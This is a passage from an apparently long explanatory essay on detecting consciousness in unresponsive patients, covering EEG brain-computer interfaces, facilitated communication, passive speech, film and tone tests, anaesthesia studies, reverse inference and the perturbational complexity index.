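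The researchers looked for activity in the inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the frontal lobe, as a sign that the person was reasoning. Activity in visual and premotor areas then showed which answer the person had reached. One patient solved the problems despite giving no outward response. This patient had already shown mental imagery in the scanner.

The frontal activity is weak evidence on its own, since many demanding tasks activate that region. The correct answers are much stronger evidence, because adding "not" to this kind of problem can reverse the answer while leaving the other words almost unchanged. A brain that only reacted to the nouns would therefore often produce the wrong pattern. This comes close to the control that Nachev and Husain asked for in 2007. Hampshire and colleagues suggest adapting the approach to other mental abilities. Their result shows that at least one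 patient who seemed unresponsive could reason about sentences, but it doesn't show how common this ability is among such patients.

### Controlling a tone in intensive care

An fMRI scanner is impractical for everyday conversation. In 2019, Jan Claassen's team detected EEG responses to commands to move their hands in 15 percent of its unresponsive patients. The team has since developed a brain-computer interface, a system that uses brain signals to control a device. In October 2026, it reported in the journal *Brain* on 41 unresponsive intensive-care patients, whom it had tested within days of a brain injury.

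*BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a task in which patients heard beeps through headphones and a recorded voice asked them to change the speed of the beeps by trying to open and close their hands. A bedside computer analysed the EEG and adjusted the beeps in real time, and the voice congratulated patients who reached the target. According to Lenz's German news report, *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (2026), 13 of the 41 patients succeeded, and they later regained consciousness and independence more often than the rest.

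The 13 patients included everyone in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation (CMD). Even if only three patients had CMD, the probability that all three would be among the 13 by chance is about 3 percent, and it is lower if more did. However, both tests use EEG and commands to move the hand, so the same muscle activity or change in alertness could produce a positive result on both.

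The hospital did not explain in its announcement how the researchers ruled out chance, but their pilot study included a control. In *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting*, Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) tested five healthy volunteers and 18 patients, 14 of whom could follow commands at the bedside. The voice told them to speed up the beeps by repeatedly opening and closing their right hand, and to slow them down by stopping. Each period lasted 15 to 50 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the program used the EEG to estimate whether the person was trying to move.

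The researchers measured success by the correlation between the program's judgements and the instructions, where 1 is perfect control and 0 is none. They then shuffled the "move" and "stop" labels 1,000 times to estimate the correlations expected by chance. All five volunteers did better than chance, as did five of the 14 patients who could follow commands, but none of the four patients who could not follow commands did. One of the successful patients, whose spinal injury had paralysed all four limbs, reached a correlation of 0.51.

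The shuffling was too lenient, for much the same reason as the statistics in Cruse's 2011 study. Each judgement used one second of EEG, and neighbouring judgements shared nine tenths of their data. A ten-minute test contained 6,000 judgements but only about 18 periods of moving or stopping. Shuffling the judgements one by one treated all 6,000 as independent, which made the correlations expected by chance too small, typically within about 0.01 of zero. Yet 12 of the 13 patients who failed had negative correlations, down to −0.23, which would be practically impossible if the shuffling had estimated chance variation realistically.

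The results for the two patients with correlations of 0.64 and 0.51 are still convincing. The correlation of 0.16 is not, because other patients had negative correlations at least as strong. If the 2026 study used the same control, some of its weaker successes may also be due to chance. Shuffling whole periods, as Goldfine's team did with Cruse's blocks, would be a better check.

Controlling a tone is also not yet conversation, because the voice tells the patient what to do with the beeps. A patient who succeeds shows that they can follow commands with feedback, but conveys nothing the staff did not already know. To make the system a means of communication, the team would have to let patients choose their response, for example by speeding up the beeps for "yes", and then ask questions with known answers. Claassen calls the interface "only a first step" and hopes that patients will eventually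 be able to tell staff whether they are hungry or in pain.

### Training patients to answer by EEG

A larger EEG study, *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026), did ask questions. It included 42 patients in hospitals, care homes and private homes, over up to 13 sessions. This is the "du Bois 2026" study whose entry rule flagged 22 to 27 percent of recordings made without any command.

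In the first two sessions, patients imagined two movements, such as lifting a weight with the right arm and moving the feet. Those who passed the entry rule went on to training, in which music or noise shifted between the left and right ear according to the movement the program detected. The final stage had runs of 48 yes-no questions, with one imagined movement for "yes" and the other for "no". A familiar caregiver had recorded the questions, which covered the patient's life and situation, simple logic, and numbers and letters. Each question came up twice, once with a true ending and once with a false one, as in "Is your name …?" followed by the right name or a wrong one.

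| Diagnosis | Started | Passed the entry rule | Reached the questions | Question runs with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 14 | 8 | 6 | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Minimally conscious state | 17 | 13 | 12 | 51 of 112 (46%) |
| Locked-in syndrome, including one complete case | 11 | 10 | 10 | 88 of 124 (71%) |

Of the 42 patients, 31 passed the entry rule. If a quarter of sessions gave false positives and patients had to pass only one of the first two, about 18 of the 42 would have passed by chance. Among the vegetative patients, chance would account for about six of the eight passes. The later results are better evidence because the rate for question runs, 46 percent, is well above a quarter.

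Du Bois and colleagues report average accuracies on the questions of 76 to 78 percent for vegetative and minimally conscious patients and over 80 percent for locked-in patients. These figures are probably too high because, like the entry rule, they depend on searching for the highest peak across 84 combinations of settings for each run. When the researchers calculated accuracy for a baseline period, they still got between 54 and 65.5 percent, although guessing should give 50.

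Reliable communication depends heavily on the true accuracy of each answer. If each answer is right 76 percent of the time, the majority of five answers to the same question is right about 91 percent of the time. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 68 percent of the time.

The program could also sort some questions correctly even if the patient imagined no movement. It learned which EEG patterns went with "yes" from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. After "Is your name", the true ending is the patient's own name and the false ending is somebody else's. Brains tend to respond differently to a person's own name even when the person isn't deciding on an answer. The analysis skips the first 0.4 seconds after each question to avoid such reactions, but they can last longer. These reactions are a weaker explanation for correct results on questions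 about logic or numbers.

In the significant question runs, the vegetative patients also did better than the minimally conscious ones. This would be surprising if the scores measured deliberate answers, though the researchers attribute it to the familiar voices. Swapping the two movements halfway through, so that the movement for "yes" now means "no", would help show whether the program detects the imagined movement or the brain's reaction to the question. Du Bois and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether patients can reliably give single yes-no answers this way, and that averaging over repeated questions might allow slow communication.

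### Who is giving the answer

A human helper can supply answers too. In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who points to letters or types. The technique spread in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly among people with autism or cerebral palsy, and produced fluent sentences that astonished many families. The helpers were usually sincere, but people can guide another person's hand with small movements they do not notice making.

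To test authorship, researchers ask about something that only the disabled person has seen. In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to 12 people with autism and to their helpers, who could not see each other's pictures. When the pictures differed, the people with autism never typed the correct name of their own picture. Some typed the name of the picture the helper had seen, which shows that those words came from the helper.

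Doctors considered Rom Houben, a Belgian injured in a car crash in 1983, vegetative for 23 years, until Steven Laureys's team in Liège found that he was conscious. He became famous in 2009, when news reports quoted an eloquent account of those years that he appeared to type on a touchscreen while a speech therapist held his hand. Early in 2010, Laureys's team showed him objects or told him words, 15 in all, while the therapist was out of the room. When she returned and supported his hand, he typed none of them correctly.

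After the failed test, the typed messages could no longer count as evidence of Houben's intelligence, his memories or how he had felt. The test did not show that he was unconscious, since the diagnosis that he was conscious rested on bedside examinations and a brain scan. A second observer can usually check a helper's reading of an eye code by watching the patient's eyes, but cannot make a similar check when the patient's hand is under the helper's.

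A brain-computer interface needs a similar test, because researchers choose its settings and may know the right answers. They could fix the settings in advance, show the patient one of four pictures, and have someone who has not seen it identify it from the brain signals. Someone guessing at random would identify five pictures in a row about once in 1,024 sets of five.

### Communication after total paralysis

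People in the complete locked-in state cannot even use an eye code. Séguin, Maby and colleagues note in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (2024) that the loss of eye movement also keeps others from detecting consciousness. Some researchers have suspected that the mind itself changes. Eliseyev and colleagues mention a "possible extinction of goal-directed thinking" among the obstacles to brain-computer interfaces. The idea is that people whose intentions never have any effect may eventually stop forming them.

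In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues seemed to refute this idea in *PLOS Biology*. They reported that four people with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had answered yes-no questions through near-infrared spectroscopy with about 70 percent accuracy. They also asked questions only the patients could answer, such as whether they were happy, and reported mostly positive replies. One family asked a man whether his daughter should marry her boyfriend, and the system produced "no" nine times out of ten.

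The computer scientist Martin Spüler reanalysed the data and found no support for the claim that the patients had communicated. In 2019 the German Research Foundation, which had funded some of the work, concluded that Chaudhary and Birbaumer had committed scientific misconduct. Its investigators found that the researchers had only partly filmed the sessions, not disclosed some of the data and given a false impression of how complete their analysis was. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper that December, though the two researchers defended their results. The retraction removes the evidence about the patients, including the reports that they were happy, but it doesn't show that they were unaware.

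In a 2022 study in *Nature Communications*, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues worked with a 34-year-old man with ALS who could no longer communicate with his eyes. Surgeons had implanted two small grids of 64 electrodes each in the motor areas of his brain. For almost three months, the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine movements, but they could not get a usable signal. They then played him a tone that rose when his nerve cells fired faster. He learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no".

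He spelled by listening to a computer read out groups of letters, choosing a group with a "yes", and then choosing a letter from it in the same way. He managed about one letter a minute. The output was intelligible on 44 of the 107 days he tried to spell. He thanked the team, said how he wanted his head positioned, and asked for particular foods and loud music by the band Tool.

The misconduct finding is a reason to seek independent confirmation, and a test using objects shown only to the patient would establish more directly whether he wrote the sentences. Still, luck cannot explain them. With 26 equally likely letters, the probability of producing any particular ten-letter string is about 1 in 141 trillion. Many strings would make sense, and most days yielded nothing readable, but random selection would still hardly ever produce a relevant request. The man also raised subjects that nobody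 had asked about, which would be unexpected given Klein's comparison with akinetic mutism.

If the report is sound, awareness, language and initiative can survive the loss of all useful movement, though it cannot show that they always do. ALS damages thinking and behaviour in some patients. This man also received his implants fairly soon after eye communication failed, so we can infer little from his case about people who have been silent for years. If someone fails to communicate through such a device, that is weak evidence that they have lost awareness. When Séguin and colleagues tested an EEG system that used attention to spoken "yes" and "no", 17 of 18 healthy volunteers performed above chance, but only two of seven people with severe paralysis did.

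## Brain responses to sounds and speech when nothing is asked

A command test detects consciousness only in patients who can understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the task, and some conscious patients cannot do all three. Researchers therefore also use *passive* tests, which play speech, a film or a series of tones and record the brain's response without asking the patient to do anything. These tests can detect responses in patients who would fail a command test, but such a response is not a deliberate action, so consciousness cannot be inferred from it in the same way.

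Edlow, Chatelle and colleagues (2017) compared both kinds of test in *Early detection of consciousness in patients with acute severe traumatic brain injury*. Their 16 patients were in intensive care, on average nine days after a head injury, and half showed no sign of language at the bedside. The patients and 16 healthy volunteers heard 24-second clips of President Kennedy's inaugural address and of orchestral music, separated by periods of rest. In another task, a voice told them to imagine squeezing their right hand.

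| Test | Healthy volunteers who responded | Patients with language at the bedside | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, fMRI | 16 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Speech, EEG | 14 of 16 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Music, fMRI | 15 of 16 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| Music, EEG | 14 of 16 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Imagined squeeze, fMRI | 11 of 16 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Imagined squeeze, EEG | 12 of 16 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 4 |

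The patient groups vary in size because some recordings failed and some patients improved between the two tests. Healthy people responded to speech more reliably than to the command. Among the patients, the fMRI response to speech did not distinguish the two groups, since five of eight responded in each.

Four of the eight patients without language at the bedside responded to the command in the scanner. Two of them did not meet the criteria for a response to speech, even though following a spoken command requires processing speech. Edlow and colleagues suggest that the patients' alertness fluctuated, but a false positive on the command test would also explain the result. Passive tests can miss people too. A 19-year-old woman in a coma responded to nothing, but had made a good recovery about six months later.

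### Speech played forwards and backwards

Comparing speech with silence detects any response to sound. A recording played backwards has much the same loudness and rate of change as the original, but no words. A brain area that responds more strongly to the forward version is probably processing language. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* reports that, in healthy listeners, this comparison identifies language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left. The primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, responds about equally to both versions, so the comparison excludes it.

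In 2005, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues played stories forward and in reverse to two men in a minimally conscious state and seven healthy volunteers. When the men heard forward stories prepared for them personally, their temporal lobes responded much as the volunteers' did. The volunteers also responded to the reversed stories, but the men responded much less, perhaps because their brains engaged less with meaningless sound. Both men had already shown signs of awareness, so the experiment showed how much language processing had survived, not whether they were conscious.

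The result can depend on the statistical threshold. *Combination of diffusion tensor and functional magnetic resonance imaging during recovery* describes a vegetative patient whose brain responses to forward and reversed stories, one month after the injury, did not differ at a strict threshold. At a looser one, activity appeared in the left temporal lobe, as it did in healthy volunteers. In Edlow's study, only nine of the 16 healthy volunteers showed more activity for forward speech. The same was true of 50 percent of the patients who showed language at the bedside and 37.5 percent of those who did not.

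Edlow and colleagues created a category for patients who show no language at the bedside and do not follow commands in the scanner, but whose brains respond to speech or music on both fMRI and EEG. Two of their patients qualified. The researchers do not count these responses as evidence of covert consciousness, because the same areas respond to speech in people who are asleep or sedated. They also mention a woman whom Schiff's group described in 1999, who had been in a vegetative state for 20 years and occasionally said a single word unrelated to anything around her. Scans showed isolated areas of working cortex in a brain that was otherwise barely active.

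Such responses may still help to predict recovery. *Diagnostic Developments in Differentiating Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome and the Minimally Conscious State*, a review, describes a study in which patients heard their own names. Two of seven vegetative patients showed activity beyond the primary auditory areas, and only those two later improved to a minimally conscious state. But in Edlow's larger group of 16, responses did not predict how well patients were doing after six months.

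### Following a film

In 2014, Lorina Naci, Adrian Owen and colleagues looked for signs that a patient could follow a story. They used an eight-minute scene from Alfred Hitchcock's *Bang! You're Dead*, in which a five-year-old boy partly loads a revolver and plays with it as if it were a toy. *Individualized assessment of residual cognition in patients with disorders of consciousness* explains that the viewer rarely knows whether there is a bullet in the chamber, so the suspense builds each time the boy pulls the trigger.

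The researchers measured how closely activity in each brain region rose and fell together across viewers. Cuts and loud noises can synchronise the visual and auditory areas of anyone who sees and hears them, so the frontal and parietal lobes are more informative. Activity there was also synchronised among healthy viewers, and it followed the suspense that other volunteers reported while watching. A scrambled version of the film, with the same sights and sounds but no plot, served as a control.

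The researchers then showed the film to two unresponsive patients. One man had been unresponsive for 16 years, but his brain activity during the film followed nearly the same course as the healthy viewers'. A separate scan later showed that he could follow commands, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. This makes it unlikely that his brain activity matched the healthy viewers' by chance.

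This is much stronger evidence of intelligence than a response to a single sentence. To feel suspense at the right moments, a viewer has to recognise the gun, remember that it is loaded and understand that the boy does not know the danger. The conclusion that the patient *felt* suspense is based on the similarity between his brain activity and that of people who said they did. Naci and colleagues tested part of this link in 2018 by playing an audio story to volunteers under propofol, a common anaesthetic. Under the drug, activity in the auditory areas and in the frontal and parietal areas became less distinct, which suggests that the usual response to a story depends on being conscious.

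The film test has practical limits too. Many patients see badly, so researchers also use a five-minute sound clip from the thriller *Taken*, in which a father hears kidnappers find his daughter while he is on the phone to her. A patient who follows the plot but finds it boring, or worries about something else, may also have brain activity that doesn't match the average viewer's. For this second problem, *The neural correlates of shared and individual experience* (2026) develops a method that relates changes in each listener's brain connections to ratings of experience, without assuming that everyone's brain passes through the same states.

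### Two rules in one series of tones

In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein, Lionel Naccache and colleagues introduced the *local-global test*, which needs neither language nor a plot. Patients hear groups of five tones. The first four are identical, and the fifth either repeats them (AAAAA) or differs (AAAAB). The local rule is that tones within a group repeat. The global rule is that one type of group is much more common than the other. The researchers switch which type is common from one block to the next.

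| Common group | Rare group | Local rule in the rare group | Global rule in the rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Broken | Broken |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | Kept | Broken |

The lower row separates the two rules. If a listener hears AAAAB AAAAB AAAAB AAAAA AAAAB, the fourth group is the surprising one, even though its tone never changes.

Suppose that eight of every ten groups are AAAAB and the other two are AAAAA. Within those ten groups, A follows A 32 times and B follows A eight times. A brain that only tracks which tone usually follows which would therefore react to the B at the end of most groups and ignore the rare AAAAA. To react to AAAAA, a brain has to store the five-tone pattern, keep it through the pauses and compare each new group with it.

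Researchers thought that only the global rule needed awareness, because noticing it meant keeping a pattern in mind for many seconds, which seemed to require consciousness. According to global workspace theory, which Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, information becomes conscious when the brain keeps it active and makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory and planning. In the 2009 experiment, attentive volunteers who noticed the global rule showed a late, widespread response when a group of tones broke it. Volunteers concentrating on a visual task did not notice the rule or show the late response, although their brains still reacted early to the B tone. *Neurons along the auditory pathway exhibit a hierarchical organization of prediction error* found that even deeply anaesthetised rats have neurons that signal an unexpected tone.

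In early studies by Naccache's group, the late response appeared almost only in patients who were conscious or soon became so. A 2021 study, *Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness*, also linked it to later recovery. Two other results weaken the case that the response requires awareness or full attention:

- Marti, Thibault and Dehaene (2014) distracted volunteers with a visual task in *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary with Context?* They expected the late response to disappear, but it survived. They concluded that the task had not fully distracted the volunteers, which is plausible but makes the original result harder to interpret.
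- Athina Tzovara and colleagues (2015) tested 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. A computer program could tell from the EEG of ten of them whether a group had followed or broken the global rule. Five of the ten were sedated and cooled at the time. Naccache and colleagues replied that the program might have picked up simpler statistical differences between the sounds.

### Seeing without knowing it

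Blindsight shows how much processing can occur without reported experience. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his field of view. When they persuaded him to guess, he pointed to lights there and told Xs from Os far more accurately than chance would predict. He was surprised by how well he had done. Another patient, T.N., lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain to two strokes. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk down a corridor without telling him that they had put obstacles in it, and he avoided every one.

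The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight may be very poor conscious vision. Some patients report a vague feeling that something is there, and people may say "I saw nothing" when an impression is too faint or strange to count as seeing. If he is right, blindsight is weaker evidence of unconscious processing, but there is other evidence. For example, pictures or words shown too briefly for people to notice still affect their next response. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of such experiments, considers the idea that experience requires signals travelling back from higher visual areas to lower ones. It warns that finding these signals whenever people are aware does not show that the signals are enough to produce awareness.

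Blindsight patients are awake and conscious of other things, so researchers use anaesthesia to study how much a brain can do when the person has no experience at all.

### Language under anaesthesia

In 2026, Vigi Katlowitz, Sameer Sheth and colleagues published recordings in *Nature* from seven people under general anaesthesia for epilepsy surgery. The surgeons were about to remove part of the temporal lobe, which gave the researchers access to the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory. They inserted thin probes that recorded hundreds of individual neurons.

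According to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*, some anesthetized patients heard a repeated tone with an occasional odd one. Their neurons did not detectably distinguish the two tones in the first few minutes, but did so increasingly over ten minutes, which suggests learning. Other patients heard stories from a podcast. Some neurons fired more for nouns and others for verbs. Neural activity also reflected meaning, so the response to "cat" was more like the response to "dog" than to "pen", and it carried information about the next word before the patient heard it. None of the patients remembered the tones or stories afterwards.

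The claim that neurons anticipate the next word needs care because words in a story depend on one another. After "the", for example, a noun is much more likely than a verb. A neuron that responds only to the current word therefore carries some information about the next one, and only an analysis that removes this dependence can show anticipation. Finding neurons that distinguish nouns from verbs also does not show that the person understands the story.

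Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* states that comprehension and prediction do not require consciousness, and that consciousness may depend on coordination between many brain regions. But the team recorded only one region and used one main anaesthetic, propofol, so the result may not apply to sleep or coma. The choice of drug probably matters, since in *Septal and Hippocampal Neurons Contribute to Auditory Relay and Fear Conditioning*, another anaesthetic, pentobarbital, silenced the responses of mouse hippocampal neurons to sound within a minute.

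### Whether the anaesthetised patients were aware

The conclusion that language processing needs no consciousness assumes that the seven patients were unconscious. *It is time to combine the two main traditions* describes the same two possibilities for the 2006 tennis experiment: either the patients had some remaining consciousness, or their brains could process information in surprisingly intricate ways without any experience.

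People who remember nothing from anaesthesia may still have been conscious, because blocking new memories is one of the main effects of general anaesthetics, as Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025) explain in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes 25 volunteers who could still respond while propofol weakened communication between the hippocampus and another region involved in memory. A person can therefore be conscious under a low dose and remember little of it.

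Anaesthetists can check for awareness during an operation with the *isolated forearm technique*. Before giving the drug that paralyses the muscles, they inflate a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the hand. They then ask the patient to squeeze. Robert Sanders and colleagues (2017) tried this with 260 patients just after inserting a breathing tube. Twelve patients (4.6 percent) squeezed on request, and five of those squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. In a 2023 study of younger adults by Richard Lennertz and colleagues, 11 percent responded.

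If the 11 percent rate of awareness applies to the patients in the *Nature* study, the chance that at least one of the seven was aware is about 56 percent, and the chance that all seven were is less than one in a million. Nield (2026) reports in *A Small Part of Your Brain May Still Be Listening Under Anesthesia* that the activity was consistent across the patients, so a few aware patients would not easily explain it.

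This calculation leaves out patients who have experiences but do not obey the instruction, because the forearm technique cannot detect them. An anaesthetised patient might be dreaming, or might hear the voice without intending to squeeze. The simpler explanation is still that the seven patients under a full anaesthetic processed words without having any experience, but the recordings do not prove it.

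### How reverse inference affects each test

All the passive tests rely on reverse inference, from a brain response to a mental process. Bayes' rule shows how much a response should change one's mind:

P(process | activation) = P(activation | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activation)

The last term includes every case in which the activation occurs:

P(activation) = P(activation | process) × P(process) + P(activation | no process) × P(no process)

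If the activation often occurs without the process, P(activation) is large and the conclusion is weak, even if the process always produces the activation. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* reports that the first visual area of the cortex responded more to forward than to reversed speech, so activity there does not show that someone is seeing. The vegetative patient who listened to stories had activity in the right parahippocampal gyrus, an area Owen's team had used as a sign of imagining a walk through the house.

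We can apply the formula to Edlow's figures, treating language at the bedside as the process and assuming that 20 percent of patients have it.

| Test | Positive if language is present | Positive if it is absent | Probability of language after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech against rest, fMRI | 62.5% | 62.5% | 20% |
| Forward against reversed speech, fMRI | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Speech against rest, EEG | 80% | 25% | 44% |

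The EEG figure of 25 percent looks best, but it represents only one patient out of four. Some patients in the third column may also have had language that the bedside examination missed. If so, the tests are better than the table suggests.

Even perfect evidence that a brain processes language would not settle whether it has experiences. That takes a second inference of the same form, which depends mainly on how often brains process language without experience. If Katlowitz and colleagues are right about their patients, this happens readily under propofol. A response to speech would then be poor evidence of experience, though still good evidence that part of the language system works.

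The value of a positive result on the local-global test depends heavily on how often unconscious patients also show the late response. Suppose that 20 percent of a group of patients are conscious and that half of those show the response. If 5 percent of the unconscious patients show it too, a positive result raises the probability that a patient is conscious from 20 to 71 percent. If 42 percent do, as in Tzovara's coma study (ten of 24 patients), the probability rises only to 23 percent. This false-positive rate applies only to her method of analysis, and only if none of the comatose patients was conscious, so other laboratories would have to measure their own.

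The film test gives stronger evidence. Frontal and parietal activity is weak evidence by itself, but a patient who was not following the plot would be much less likely to show activity that tracked it for eight minutes. However, fMRI measurements taken close together are not independent, and neither were the EEG trials in Cruse's study, so matches occur by chance more often than they would with the same number of independent scans. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patient's activity with healthy viewers' response to a different part of the film.

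### The tone test in monkeys

The local-global test needs no words, so researchers can give it to animals unchanged. In a 2014 study, Lynn Uhrig, Béchir Jarraya and colleagues played the tones to awake macaques in an fMRI scanner. Groups of tones that broke the local rule activated mostly auditory areas, while those that broke the global rule also activated prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, a network similar to the one in humans.

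In 2016 they reported on the same test under anaesthesia. The monkeys' auditory cortex still responded to sounds, but increasing doses of propofol progressively disorganised the response to the global rule, and ketamine, another anaesthetic, abolished it. These results fit the theory, but propofol also abolished the response to the local rule, which should have survived if it needs no awareness. Responses to unexpected events do survive in other anaesthetised animals. *Expectation violations enhance neuronal encoding of sensory information* found that neurons in the visual cortex of three mice under urethane still encoded unexpected images more strongly, as they did in awake mice. Whether such a response survives seems to depend on the drug, the species and the type of signal, as well as on consciousness.

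People often describe vivid dreams after ketamine anaesthesia, so they can have experiences while cut off from the sounds around them. If the same is true of monkeys, those that lose the response to the global rule under ketamine may no longer take in the tones but still have experiences.

The awake monkeys' response is good evidence of cognition. Their brains learned a pattern that lasted several seconds and detected exceptions to it, with no training on the tones and no reward for noticing them. The response also shows that a similar network does this in monkeys and humans, whose ancestors separated roughly 25 to 30 million years ago.

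The response is weaker evidence of experience in monkeys. Researchers linked the late response to awareness in humans by asking volunteers whether they had noticed the rule, but a passive test gives monkeys no way to report what they noticed. Researchers can measure how often the response occurs in anaesthetised monkeys, but to count those monkeys as unconscious, they must assume that anaesthesia affects monkey experience as it affects ours. That assumption is reasonable for a close relative with a similar brain. Still, the experiment cannot rule out that a monkey's brain detects the pattern without awareness, just as people with damaged visual cortex can respond to things they say they do not see.

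If an animal shows no such response, that is even weaker evidence that it lacks experiences. It may hear a different range of pitches, forget the pattern during the pauses or process sounds in a brain without a prefrontal cortex. A bird or an octopus could fail the test for any of these reasons and still have experiences.

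## Measures of brain complexity in patients and animals

A conscious patient can fail every test that uses speech or tones because they are deaf or not paying attention. Researchers can instead stimulate the cortex directly with a magnetic pulse and record how the activity spreads, which doesn't require the patient to hear, understand or do anything. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced a score for this response, the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

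PCI is based on two features of experience. Someone looking at a busy street has a single experience of the whole scene, and that experience differs from countless others the person could have had. Casali and colleagues reasoned that a brain capable of such experiences needs areas that influence one another (integration) but don't all do the same thing (differentiation). They designed PCI to be high only when a brain shows both.

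### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The measurement has six steps:

1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which sets off electrical activity in a small patch of cortex. This is called transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The researchers give 150 or more pulses, about two seconds apart, while earphones play noise to hide the click of the coil.
2. About 60 electrodes record the EEG for the first 300 milliseconds after each pulse. A program averages the recordings.
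3. A computer model of the head estimates which points on the cortex produced the voltages.
4. A statistical test compares each point at each moment with its activity before the pulse. The program writes 1 if the point is significantly active and 0 if it is not. The result is a grid with a row for each point and a column for each moment.
5. A compression method called Lempel-Ziv cuts the digits into pieces and counts how many different pieces it needs.
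6. The program divides this count by roughly the number of pieces that a random string would need if it had the same length and the same share of ones.

In symbols, if the method needs c pieces for a grid with L digits, of which a share p are ones:

PCI = c × log₂L ÷ (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A value near 1 means the response is about as irregular as random digits, and a value near 0 means it is very repetitive.

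### Compressing a response by hand

For example, a grid of four brain areas at five moments, written out one moment at a time, makes a string of 20 digits. Lempel-Ziv compression reads the string from left to right and divides it into pieces. Each piece grows until it no longer repeats something that began earlier in the string, and then a new piece starts.

| Response | Digits, grouped by moment | Pieces | Count |
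|---|---|---|---|
| Local: only the first area responds | 1000 1000 1000 1000 1000 | 1 · 0 · 001 · 000100010001000 | 4 |
| Uniform: all areas switch on, then off | 1111 1111 1111 0000 0000 | 1 · 111111111110 · 0000000 | 3 |
| Varied: areas respond at different times | 1011 0001 0111 1010 0011 | 1 · 0 · 11 · 00 · 010 · 111 · 1010 · 0011 | 8 |

The local response is simple because it repeats one short pattern. The uniform response involves every area, but the activity in one area is enough to predict the rest. Only the varied response keeps producing new patterns.

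The formula gives inflated values for strings this short, and the contrast is much clearer with 1,000 digits. The local pattern would still need four pieces and the uniform pattern three, while coin flips would need about 100. The formula then gives about 0.05 for the local response, 0.03 for the uniform one and 1 for the coin flips. Real responses are less regular, so even deeply anaesthetised people score above 0.1.

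Electrical noise could raise the score, because random digits score highest. The averaging and the statistical test are meant to prevent this. Noise differs from pulse to pulse, so most of it cancels out in the average and becomes zeros in the grid.

Casali and colleagues found both kinds of simple response in one volunteer during deep sleep. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a varied chain of activity, with a PCI of 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief response close to the coil. A stronger pulse produced a slow wave across much of the cortex, with many areas active together. The two sleep responses had PCIs of 0.21 and 0.23, although one was far larger than the other.

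A later version of the index, based on *state transitions*, does not need the model of the head. It combines the electrode signals into a few components, each a pattern of voltages that rise and fall together. For each component, the program counts how often the signal moves between distinct levels after the pulse, subtracts a similar count from before the pulse, and adds up the results. The index is low for a uniform response, which has few components, and for a brief local response, which has few transitions. The calculation takes less than a second and also works with electrodes inside the brain. But the index has no upper limit of 1, so researchers cannot compare its values with those of the original PCI.

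### Setting the cutoff

Casali and colleagues measured PCI in 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
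| Minimally conscious state (MCS) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from MCS | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In one further recording, a volunteer in REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. Healthy people who were awake scored well above unconscious people. But the lowest score in a minimally conscious patient was only 0.01 above the highest in an unconscious person, so small measurement errors could change a patient's classification.

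Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set a formal cutoff in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. Their benchmark group was 102 healthy people and 48 conscious patients with brain injuries, all of whom could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been having experiences. They counted dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia as conscious if the person later described an experience, and deep sleep and the other anaesthetics as unconscious if the person reported none on waking.

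For each possible cutoff, the researchers calculated what share of the conscious group scored above it and what share of the unconscious group did. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. The true error rate may be above zero, because they chose the cutoff to fit these people. Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, if 50 unconscious people all scored below it, the true false-positive rate could be almost 6 percent.

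### Patients above the cutoff

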